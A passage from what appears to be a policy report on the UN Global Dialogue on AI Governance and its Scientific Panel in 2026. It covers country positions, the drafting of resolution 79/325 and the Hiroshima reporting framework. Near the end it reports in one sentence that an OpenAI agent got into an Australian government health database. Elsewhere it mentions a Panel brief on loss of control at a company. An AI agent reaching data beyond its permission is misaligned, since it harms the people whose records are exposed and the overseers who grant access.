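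Japan then spoke again, this time as a government, saying that about 70 countries and regions, some of them in the global South, had endorsed the Hiroshima principles through a "Friends Group". This was presumably a reply to anyone who thought of Hiroshima as a text for seven rich countries, but it is only a partial one, because countries can endorse principles they did not help write. Australia took the broadest view. It listed the AI summits and the Hiroshima process alongside regional work in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, and argued that governments should build on all of it rather than start again.

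The safety institutes' work reached the Dialogue through the second panel. Malhotra described a growing network of institutes that work together on ways of testing models, and noted that the UK currently chairs it. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Panel who works at Australia's national science agency, described a joint exercise in which the network's institutes all used the same method to test language models, but each covered different languages. Lu said the combined results were richer than any one country could have produced.

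Speakers at the Dialogue also presented two outputs from groups of scientists. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report said it complemented the UN Panel's report and warned that nobody could still dismiss frontier risks as speculative. A representative of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, presented ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which about 100 experts had agreed in Singapore in May. Working tools already exist for some of the principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Others, on how to govern large numbers of interacting agents, remain open research questions.

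Nobody in the three hours mentioned the Seoul commitments by name. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, did not mention them either when he told the closing plenary that AI had raced ahead of governance over the past year. Microsoft is one of the companies that made the commitments, and Smith had a good opportunity to explain what it had done about them.

Lu came closest to the content of the commitments when she said that a system should not go into use if its risk is above "the threshold set by the government". In Seoul, companies had promised to hold back a model above a threshold, but they set the threshold themselves, which is the part that critics like least. Lu kept the distinctive idea of a threshold but had the government set it. The Panel could not have published this advice as a body, because it is barred from prescribing policy.

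### Who objected, and to what

Pakistan objected most directly. Its delegate complained that a small number of states and firms were setting the standards for trustworthy AI "through national safety institutes and frameworks" in which most countries have no voice, so the standards would be "exported rather than shared". Pakistan wanted safety norms to come from UN processes where all countries take part as equals. Bangladesh made the same point more briefly and also wanted binding legal obligations.

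The two countries objected to who had written the Hiroshima code and the tests, not to any particular provision or test. Pakistan also asked for shared tools and pooled expertise so that developing countries could check models for themselves, because a country cannot trust what it cannot assess. The safety institutes Pakistan had complained about are among the few bodies that could provide that help.

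The underlying disagreement is about where common work should begin. Australia and Japan wanted to start from existing texts, which saves time and draws on people who have already tested frontier models, while Pakistan wanted to start at the UN.

Pakistan's argument is strongest for thresholds, since they are partly a political choice and a country whose citizens bear the risk has a good claim to help set them. The argument is weaker for test methods, because a model that can break into a computer network can do so whoever designed the test. But the choice of languages and settings still affects the result. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who led the discussion with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. If only a few countries choose the tests, these failures may go unnoticed.

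South Africa and Brazil had reservations about the outside texts but did not reject them. South Africa's delegate credited the Hiroshima and OECD principles with establishing a shared baseline, but said that AI had since moved into sensitive areas such as defence and national security. The Dialogue can do little about this gap, since its mandate excludes military AI. Brazil wanted the UN to connect existing initiatives and prevent developing countries from becoming "rule takers". Its approach was closer to Japan's than to Pakistan's, though it insisted that each state must remain free to regulate in its own way.

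Other governments disagreed about whether voluntary commitments are enough. In the final plenary, which the UN published as *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Austria's state secretary said voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding global framework. The American representative said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation.

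She did not mention the Seoul commitments, although her remarks sound like an argument for them, and she spoke of bilateral diplomacy and the spread of American AI rather than of the UN. The commitments made by smaller groups therefore had fewer defenders in Geneva than one might expect. Countries that want binding rules consider them too weak. The United States, which has the most frontier developers and favours the voluntary approach, did not use the Dialogue to promote them.

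### What most governments talked about

The safety discussion gives a slightly misleading picture of the meeting, because governments that cared about frontier AI chose to attend it. The plenary that afternoon is a better guide to general priorities, since ministers could speak about whatever they liked. Only three of its 27 speakers named anything from the OECD, the G7 or the AI summits. Germany and the Netherlands cited the OECD's principles, and India cited those of its own summit. Singapore mentioned the research priorities that scientists had agreed on at a meeting it hosted.

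By contrast, at least twelve speakers asked for help with infrastructure, skills, computing power or money. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Zimbabwe and Pakistan backed a proposed global fund for AI. Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's computing power for AI. Malawi's said that countries without reliable electricity or cheap data face an impossible choice between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind.

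That phrase is a challenge to anyone who hopes the Dialogue will spread safety commitments. Nobody in the plenary argued that safety does not matter, and many ministers mentioned safe AI and protecting children. But a government that cannot yet train regulators has little use for a detailed code for frontier developers, and may suspect that others will help it only if it accepts one. The institutes' offer to share testing tools suits such governments much better than the G7's offer of a code.

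### The two sessions about outside initiatives

The organisers set aside ninety minutes on the second day for initiatives outside the Dialogue. UN Web TV's official description, *AI Governance Initiatives & Approaches*, lists the three questions they set for the panel: what lessons existing initiatives had produced, where they converged, and how the Dialogue could help place them in a broader landscape and "avoid duplication". The organisers were directly inviting the panel to explain how the G7, the summits and the UN should divide the work. This also revived a question the International Chamber of Commerce had put to negotiators a year earlier, whether the Dialogue would complement the AI summits or replace them.

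In reply, one panellist argued that important ideas about governing the internet had come from outside the UN, and that the UN had let them flourish and found ways to work with them. His example was a process led by Brazil that produced principles for how governments, companies and civil society should take decisions together. This precedent is encouraging for the smaller groups, but it is not a close match, because Brazil opened its process to all kinds of participants, while the G7 and the institutes choose their members.

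Three agencies presented the session's only scheduled launch, an online catalogue of more than 1,000 AI projects from across the UN system. An official of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, said the catalogue lists 623 initiatives to build capacity, but only 87 involve more than one UN body. The UN wants to help outside initiatives fit together, but it evidently has similar trouble with its own, as Guy Ryder, its under-secretary-general for policy, acknowledged later that afternoon.

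Ryder was speaking in the final session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", where the moderator asked him how the UN could connect the many efforts under way elsewhere. He replied that the UN's advantage was the legitimacy of having every country as a member, and that it could reach out to the G7, the G20 and the various summits as "a reference point and a gathering". That role would not require the G7 or a summit host to report to the UN, and he proposed no procedure for them to do so.

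The leaders of the four discussions then had two minutes each to report back. Finlay listed what a shared minimum baseline for AI could build on, including international law, human rights frameworks, the Hiroshima process and "the body of pledges from the AI summits". This was the furthest any club commitment got in Geneva. She said it in the plenary and no one contradicted her, but she was not asking governments to approve the commitments. The pledges she meant presumably include the Seoul commitments.

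She responded to the objections when she summed up that morning's safety discussion. She said that a baseline already largely existed and that the task was to consolidate and develop it. She added that the frameworks behind it should come from the world's majority as well as from a few powerful nations. Japan and Pakistan could both find their own views in this. A negotiated text would have had to specify which existing frameworks count, and the two countries disagree on that.

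### What the Co-Chairs kept

López told reporters that the summary would draw on the written submissions, the consultations and the two days of debate. The organisers of the safety discussion also collected priorities on sticky notes. They asked everyone in the room to find a stranger and agree in four minutes on one priority for the Co-Chairs to report.

The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary in September 2026. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw convergence emerging:

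- AI promises a great deal for development and for people, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life.
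- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and institutions, and the UN is unusually well placed to make existing initiatives more coherent.

The list follows the four discussions fairly closely, except that safety has almost disappeared. The first area mentions risks in general terms and the third mentions harm to children, but none of the four mentions model testing or frontier AI. Only the interoperability half of the safety discussion remains, in the fourth area. That area refers to the Hiroshima process and the summit pledges, which Finlay had named from the podium, only as "existing initiatives".

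The Co-Chairs may have had a good reason to leave the Hiroshima code out of the areas of convergence. An area of convergence is something on which nearly everyone agreed, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had made clear that they did not regard texts by a few countries as a common foundation. The same reasoning does not explain the treatment of safety, which nobody had spoken against. The most likely explanation is that many more governments had come to talk about capacity than about safety.

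The summary's wording matters because López told reporters that the summary and the Panel's report would together be the foundation for the second Dialogue, in May 2027, and for the common understandings that governments are to reach that year. A diplomat who wants to bring in the Hiroshima code can point to the phrase about existing initiatives, but an opponent can reply that the Co-Chairs found agreement only on making those initiatives more coherent, not on endorsing any of them.

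Global Partners Digital notes that a summary governments do not negotiate carries less political weight. But it also gives the Co-Chairs more freedom, because they can mention a commitment without anyone's permission. Advocates therefore tried to influence the text. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on deepfakes, asked from the floor for the summary to include measures to show where images and recordings come from, and interoperability tied to existing frameworks, including the Hiroshima process. The four areas of convergence mention neither deepfakes nor any framework by name.

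In late July, several civil society coalitions published their own account of the meeting. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the Co-Chairs' stewardship and lists points the coalitions thought the summary should recognise, along with the gaps they saw.

### From talk to action

At the opening press briefing, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would produce anything concrete, such as a joint statement. López pointed to the summary and to an online "partnership hub", where governments and organisations can post projects already under way. She added that participants had told the Co-Chairs they wanted more than speeches.

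Many speakers shared the reporter's doubt. Halla Tómasdóttir, the president of Iceland, warned the plenary that principles without practice "can inspire false comfort". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said that AI now changes every quarter and that governance on a yearly schedule will not keep up. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that participation changes little unless it has "clear docking points into institutions and power".

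People who had sent submissions or attended side events had a more specific complaint, that UN processes had not shown how anyone's input shapes the outcome. Four separate groups reached this conclusion at a meeting that the Global Network Initiative and its partners held immediately after the Dialogue, though they also concluded that the processes had succeeded in creating places to exchange views. An organisation that sent one of the 1,500 submissions can read the summary and guess whether its submission had any effect, but it has no way to trace this.

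The organisers answer that the Dialogue was never meant to do the work of the bodies that write and apply commitments. In her closing remarks, López said its task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them". Ryder's description of the UN as a reference point rests on the same idea. On this view, the G7, the institutes, the standards bodies and national governments take action, and the Dialogue succeeds if what countries hear there changes what they do at home.

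The answer is a fair account of the mandate, which allows little beyond discussion. It also gives the smaller groups an audience of 163 countries, which they cannot provide for themselves. But it does not rebut the critics' main point. Connecting the Dialogue to the G7 would require someone to carry questions in one direction and answers in the other, and the UN has not assigned anyone to do this.

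To fill the gap, Bogantes proposed that countries work on "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in many languages. Later they would recognise each other's testing and certification. Much of this exists in some form in the Hiroshima reporting framework and the institutes' joint tests, so her plan would put both to practical use without asking any government to endorse the groups behind them. She did not say who should do the work or pay for it.

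Finlay wanted each Dialogue to measure the field's progress against an agreed baseline. If the baseline included the summit pledges, as she suggested, companies would have to account for the Seoul commitments in front of governments that had no part in them. This would help turn talk into action, because a company that had published no safety framework, or had ignored its own, would have to explain itself publicly every year. The plan would require an agreed baseline and someone to measure progress, and the Dialogue had neither at the end of its first meeting.

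## How governments could agree on a text by September 2027

A baseline like the one Rebecca Finlay proposed in Geneva would need a text that governments accept. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 provides for one only in paragraph 8, which tasks the second Dialogue's Co-Chairs with running talks in which governments are to settle "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. Governments don't have to approve the Panel's reports or the Co-Chairs' summaries. Under the resolution, then, these talks are the only way for governments at the UN to accept a promise made in Seoul or in the G7.

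### What paragraph 8 requires

The Co-Chairs must consult governments, and only governments can agree on the text. Companies and civil society groups can send contributions, which the Co-Chairs must take into account along with the summaries of earlier Dialogues. The result then feeds into the Compact's high-level review in September 2027 and into later talks.

The Assembly left most other details open. It did not specify a form, so the common understandings could be a long declaration or a one-page list attached to a letter. It set no deadline apart from the review itself and did not say what happens if governments fail to agree. It also did not say how governments should decide, though the word "agree" and usual UN practice both suggest consensus, meaning that no government objects strongly enough to block the text. Finally, it did not define "priority areas". The Co-Chairs will presumably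 start from the Dialogue's seven subjects, but they could choose only two.

The Assembly named the Dialogue summaries and outside contributions as material for the consultations but, oddly, left out the Panel's reports. The Co-Chairs are free to use them, but a government that dislikes one of the Panel's findings could argue that nobody has a duty to consider it.

### How the paragraph changed

The drafters rewrote this clause in every revision, and more thoroughly than almost any other part of the resolution. The entry for the first revision (rev1) comes from CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

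| Version | What governments would produce | Who would lead the talks | What a club commitment could have become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev1, 15 May 2025 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt, when the Dialogue met in New York | The Co-Chairs of that Dialogue | A line in an Assembly declaration, open to strengthening in later ones |
| Rev2, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the high-level review | Not specified | A passage in a longer agreement on digital cooperation |
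| Rev3, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution, adopted before the review | Two Co-Facilitators | A recommendation to states, or a task for the UN |
| Rev4, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by all stakeholders | The co-facilitators of the review | A promise that companies could sign as well |
| Adopted, 26 August | Common understandings on priority areas | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue | A point that governments agree is a priority |

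Rev1 would have had the Co-Chairs hold informal consultations on a declaration before each Dialogue in New York, so governments that failed to include risk thresholds in one declaration could have tried again in the next. It would also have created a "Plenary on AI", an Assembly body meeting twice a year, where delegates could have kept debating the wording between Dialogues. Rev2 dropped both ideas.

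The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June (rev2) would have guaranteed AI governance a "substantive chapter" in the review, alongside connectivity, data governance and everything else in the Compact. Covering so many subjects in one document invites trading between them. A developing country might have accepted a sentence on testing frontier models in return for one on financing data centres, or a rich country might have dropped the testing sentence to avoid paying for data centres.

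Rev3, the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June, was probably the most useful version for the smaller groups. An Assembly resolution cannot bind states, but it can give the UN work to do. Under this draft, governments could have asked the Secretary-General to report each year on which developers publish safety frameworks, or invited the Panel to study whether those frameworks change anything. Governments can also adopt a resolution by majority vote if they have to, but an "understanding" could hardly be called common if some of them had voted against it.

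The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July (rev4) had the firmest process, because it called for "negotiations" between governments where the final text calls only for "consultations". It was also the only version that would have let companies endorse the result. This matters for the Seoul promises, which companies made. Microsoft or OpenAI could have endorsed a declaration that Kenya and Pakistan had helped to write, which would have partly answered Pakistan's complaint in Geneva that a few countries export their standards to everyone else. The adopted resolution replaced the right to endorse with a right to contribute, so companies can comment during the talks but cannot sign the result.

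Nobody seems to have published the reason for the retreat. The co-facilitators put rev4 under a silence procedure, somebody presumably objected, and paragraph 8 was among the passages that changed afterwards. So the declaration is a likely cause of the objection, but the drafts do not show who objected.

Under the final wording, the two ambassadors who chair the debate in May 2027 will also run the consultations. This is one practical advantage over the earlier drafts, rev3 and rev4, under which somebody else would have had to work from the ambassadors' summary.

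### The calendar

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of the Republic of Korea. Their Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. According to the United Nations, the Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue. The high-level review follows in September.

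Williams and Cha, the second pair of Co-Chairs, had 199 days between their appointment and the opening of their Dialogue. The first pair counted 248 days of work before Geneva, and they did not have to negotiate a text. They published their summary nine weeks after Geneva. At that pace, the second summary would appear in early July 2027, about two months before the review.

The Co-Chairs must decide when to start drafting. If they consult governments over the winter, they can bring a draft to New York in May, where companies, academics and smaller delegations could react to it. If they wait for the Dialogue, they will know better what governments want but will have to settle everything over the summer, when many delegations are also preparing for the review. Starting in the winter looks better, although governments may hold back concessions until September either way.

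By early December there was little sign of which course they would take. The UN's page on the Dialogue gave the dates and the Co-Chairs' names but no timetable for consultations. On 12 November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) said the Co-Chairs were still working on a roadmap for the months ahead.

South Korea, Cha's country, hosted the summit at which companies made the Seoul commitments. A chair is supposed to be neutral, so this gives the commitments no privileged place, but he will already be familiar with them. In February 2026 he had co-hosted a meeting of diplomats and experts with the ambassador of Kenya and a British deputy ambassador. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary by the United Nations Foundation, the charity that provided the room, records "strong cautions against duplication with existing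 forums and mandate drift" and the view that the Dialogue's credibility depends on concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". Participants named the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by then, because António Guterres, who championed both bodies, is stepping down. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The Secretary-General has no say in what governments agree, but the resolution asks them to facilitate support for both bodies within existing resources, so a successor with other priorities could do less for them. The Group of 77 says UNESCO and ITU lead the Dialogue's secretariat. Both agencies elect their own heads, so the Dialogue depends less on who is Secretary-General.

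### Whether the two bodies continue

In paragraph 12, the Assembly decided that the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the high-level review. The rev2 draft used "shall be reviewed" instead, so the Assembly can now complete the review without discussing either body.

Whether the Dialogue continues after September 2027 is disputed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a regular discussion among researchers and officials, on the summer's summits. Participants noted that the Panel had a three-year mandate but the Dialogue had only one more meeting. The resolution supports a more generous reading, because the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually", with no end date, and said only that it would "initially"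 meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. On that reading, neither body expires in September 2027 unless governments end it.

The practical position is weaker than the legal one, and it differs between the bodies.

- **If the Assembly decides nothing,** the Panel's members serve until 11 February 2029 and go on writing annual reports. After that the seats are empty until the Assembly appoints new people. The Dialogue would be due back in Geneva in 2028, since it alternates between the two cities, but somebody would have to find a UN conference to attach it to and persuade ministers to come to a meeting that governments had not bothered to renew.
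- **If it ends only the Dialogue,** the Panel loses the meeting at which it presents its report. It could still brief the General Assembly twice a year and cite whatever it likes. Outside governments would lose the one yearly occasion on which they can question a company about its promises in front of everybody.
- **If it ends only the Panel,** governments could still meet and agree texts, but they would have to find their evidence elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report would be the obvious substitute, so a report that came out of the first AI summit might matter more at the UN without the Panel than with it.

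One government can block the common understandings more easily than it can block the renewal of the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly can renew both bodies by a vote, and it has already found a large majority for the Panel. The common understandings need much wider agreement. A state that dislikes the whole effort could use this to bargain, for example by offering not to oppose renewal in exchange for a bland text.

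### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. At the time, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world", according to the UN summary. Less than six months later, the United States forced the recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost it 117 to 2.

According to the United Nations, the American delegate objected to "the establishment of the [Panel] as currently constituted". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. But the Assembly had established the Panel in August, under the same American administration, and in February it had only the list of names left to decide. The vote could have delayed the Panel but could not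 have undone the August resolution.

American opposition had become public in the meantime. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces it to a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. The United States had been able to let the resolution through in August without supporting it, because consensus at the UN requires only that no country call for a vote.

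America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia and China, the Star Tribune reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a leading state-owned bank. Another 72 member states did not vote, which is common on appointments and is weak evidence of their views. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, and Mexico regretted that the vote had taken place.

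Even if governments reach a consensus on the common understandings in 2027, any of them could easily let the wording pass in the summer and attack it by the winter. The UN can act despite American opposition when everyone else is willing, so the other governments will have to decide how much content they would give up to keep the United States from objecting.

### The United States

In 2026 the United States very broadly rejected global AI governance but left some narrow openings. At the New Delhi summit, eight days after the vote, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he presented this as continuing Vice President Vance's effort the year before to move the conversation "from safety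 to opportunity".

The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, to the Geneva meeting, even though it had called the meeting an overreach five months earlier. Tanner and colleagues summarise her remarks as a case for adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was objecting to where dialogue might lead, which leaves some room for dialogue itself.

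Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was more specific in June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes him as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided.

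*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dialogue between the two governments in September, in the same week that President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). So the administration will discuss particular dangers with a rival while rejecting general rules in public. A text on common understandings has a chance in Washington if it names harms and creates no institution, standard or review. It has almost no chance if it can be described as governance. That is a problem because the Assembly used the phrase "international artificial intelligence governance" in paragraph 8.

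### China and its new organisation

At the Geneva Dialogue, by contrast, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted governments to "uphold the role of the UN as the main channel" and concentrate on building capacity. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) also gives his definition of digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose their AI products without being forced to take sides. This definition is fairly clearly aimed at American pressure on countries that use Chinese models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

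Ten days after Jia spoke, China founded an organisation outside that framework. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Guterres attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. Seven more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

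Pakistan also helped found WAICO, nine days after it complained in Geneva about small groups of states setting AI standards in which others have no voice. The two positions are compatible if Pakistan's concern is to be present when the rules are written, because it was present at WAICO's founding. But WAICO is still a limited group with no Western members.

It is not clear that WAICO will do much. Participants in the July forum thought it was closer to an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and observed that China has built capacity abroad mostly by releasing open models. WAICO could still complicate the consultations. If Japan asks for a reference to the Hiroshima process, China can ask for one to WAICO, which the United States would be very unlikely to accept. The easy way to avoid this dispute is to mention "existing initiatives" without naming any, as the first Co-Chairs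 did in their areas of convergence.

The United States has also been gathering partners. At its Pax Silica summit on chip and AI supply chains in June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring growth. Some participants in the July forum feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. Costa Rica, which led the talks on resolution 79/325 with Spain, joined Pax Silica that month, and so did El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the Dialogue. Governments evidently do not see joining one group as a reason to leave the UN process.

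### The G77 and the European Union

The G77 has enough members to win a vote, since more than two thirds of the UN's member states belong to it. Its central demand since the negotiations began has been capacity-building and a real part in shaping the rules. Its negotiators accepted a weaker paragraph 8 and a mandate without funding, so they will probably expect something in return in 2027.

Tanner and colleagues report that, in the submissions made during preparations for Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Only governments will agree on the text, so safety testing will start with a lower priority in the consultations than it had in the submissions as a whole.

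The G77 is also less united than its joint statements imply. Two G77 countries, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote for the Panel's members. China negotiates alongside the group, and India wants the Panel kept strictly away from policy. Brazil wants to connect existing initiatives, while Pakistan would rather start afresh. A text on computing power and training would unite the group better than one on frontier models.

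The EU cares most about process. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the Commission official Roberto Viola asked for an independent Panel "free of any external pressure or influence" and a real role for participants other than governments. He warned against a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost, and mentioned timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness as lessons from recent events in frontier AI. The EU has its own AI law and can regulate without the UN, and Viola did not ask other countries to copy that law.

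His modest test of success was more clarity about opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together "in structured and transparent ways". The EU could presumably accept a short text if it protects the Panel and other participants have had a say in it. The EU will also want both bodies to survive the review.

All four positions are compatible with some form of capacity-building, although the United States prefers to export its own products and the G77 wants public money. On frontier AI, they overlap on particular harms, such as attacks on computer systems, but hardly at all on what developers should promise in advance.

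### De Mooij's proposals

Joris de Mooij, a researcher at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, published three articles on the UN process between September and November 2026. In the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), he argues that whether broad participation turns into common political understanding will depend on what happens between the two Dialogues. Two days of speeches in May cannot produce that understanding. He wants the new Co-Chairs to begin from both the points of convergence and the gaps in the first summary.

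His November article also recommends that they use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and for the structure of the Dialogue, which would correct the omission in paragraph 8. The first Co-Chairs found that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The proposal is appealing because a list of priorities from 40 scientists is harder to dismiss than one from a rival delegation.

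It also carries a risk for the Panel, whose members have avoided recommendations so that governments will trust the evidence. If its findings start to determine what governments negotiate about, governments will have a stronger motive to pressure its members or to argue over who sits on the Panel in 2029. The Panel's first brief concerned loss of control at an American company, so making loss of control a priority area would test the Panel's independence and risk antagonizing the United States.

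De Mooij's third suggestion is to build on the protection of children, a theme that stood out in the first summary. Child protection looks like the best opportunity for taking up a commitment made elsewhere. In June, G7 leaders meeting in Évian adopted a declaration on a safer digital space for minors. According to Tanner and colleagues, its contents include AI systems suited to the user's age and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse. The United States belongs to the G7, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva, and the EU gave the subject a full paragraph in its statement there. The Panel plans a brief on AI and children.

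However, the leaders' texts from the same G7 meeting did not mention the Hiroshima process, even though ministers had updated the reporting framework for its code in May. It therefore seems unlikely that 193 governments would endorse the code by name.

In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had proposed in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the process lead to a Global AI Governance Roadmap with annexes. Annexes could be useful for commitments made by smaller groups, because governments could agree on a short main text and attach more detailed material, such as a testing method or an incident reporting form, without every state having to accept it line by line. But negotiators sometimes fight as hard over an annex as over the main text, especially when the annex names a group to which their country does not belong.

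### Is a modest text worth having?

The main difficulty, as De Mooij himself points out, is that the UN's legitimacy comes from including everybody, which also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. When a text needs consensus, any government can remove a sentence it dislikes, but to add one it must persuade all the others. The United States would strike out anything resembling a standard, China anything that intrudes on sovereignty, and several developing countries anything that looks like a condition on receiving help. Governments might be left agreeing that AI brings opportunities and risks and that countries need capacity, which the first Co-Chairs have already written without negotiations.

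The drafting of paragraph 8 supports this view, since governments went from a declaration to a resolution to "common understandings" in about three months. The New Delhi declaration also supports it, since it had the most endorsers of any summit text and the weakest content. Participants in the July forum doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive that September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

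Supporters reply that universal agreement is worth something even when it has little content. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* reports that many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because the UN is the only platform where every country can take part. Demand for such a platform has grown. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

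The Global Digital Compact is a better argument for a UN text than legitimacy in the abstract. Its AI section was short and general, and many readers in 2024 could have called it a lowest common denominator. But it included a decision to create the Panel and the Dialogue, which governments carried out within a year. A weak text can matter a good deal if it requires somebody to do something specific. A common understanding that merely welcomes voluntary commitments would therefore be worth little, and it might even do harm, because a company could cite it as the UN's approval of whatever the company was already doing.

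The pessimists' argument is strongest when the text is broad, because each added subject gives more governments a reason to object. Several people have proposed narrower agreements. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed shared systems for evaluating frontier models. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for rapid systems to report and classify incidents.

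The mandate is limited to non-military AI, so the common understandings could apply the ban in Amodei's example to private groups but not to a state's own weapons programme.

A common definition of an AI incident looks more promising. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, and a country in that position needs to describe what happened in terms that others recognise. The smaller groups have already done much of the work. The OECD has a taxonomy of incidents, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about them in Évian, and de Mooij reports a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China. Helberg's openness to coordination on "real-world harms" also suggests that agreement is possible. A shared definition would place little burden on developing countries and would entitle them to information.

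Governments could fail to agree even on how to define and report AI incidents. They would have to settle whether an incident includes near misses or only harm that has happened, whether companies or states must report, and who keeps the list. The United States would probably insist that reporting stay voluntary and that no UN office run it. A definition with no reporting duty would be a small result for a year's work, but the OECD, the safety institutes and any health ministry would then be counting the same things.

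If Williams and Cha cannot reach agreement by September, the resolution does not prevent them from setting out the disputed points in their own summary of the second Dialogue. The review could take up or ignore those points, and no government would be committed to any of them.

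## Three outside outputs followed through the two bodies

Besides its work on AI incidents, the OECD has offered the Dialogue the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code, which its written submission for the Geneva meeting presented as something governments could build on. That framework, the Seoul commitments and the AI safety institutes' joint tests are the most concrete things that smaller groups have produced on frontier AI. By December 2026, all three had come up in some form at the Dialogue or in the Panel's work, but governments had not agreed on anything about them at the UN.

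### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The only duty of companies that use the framework is to describe publicly how they follow the code's eleven actions. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code, and 20 organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The OECD publishes the answers in full, under the company's name. The answers are self-reported, and the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

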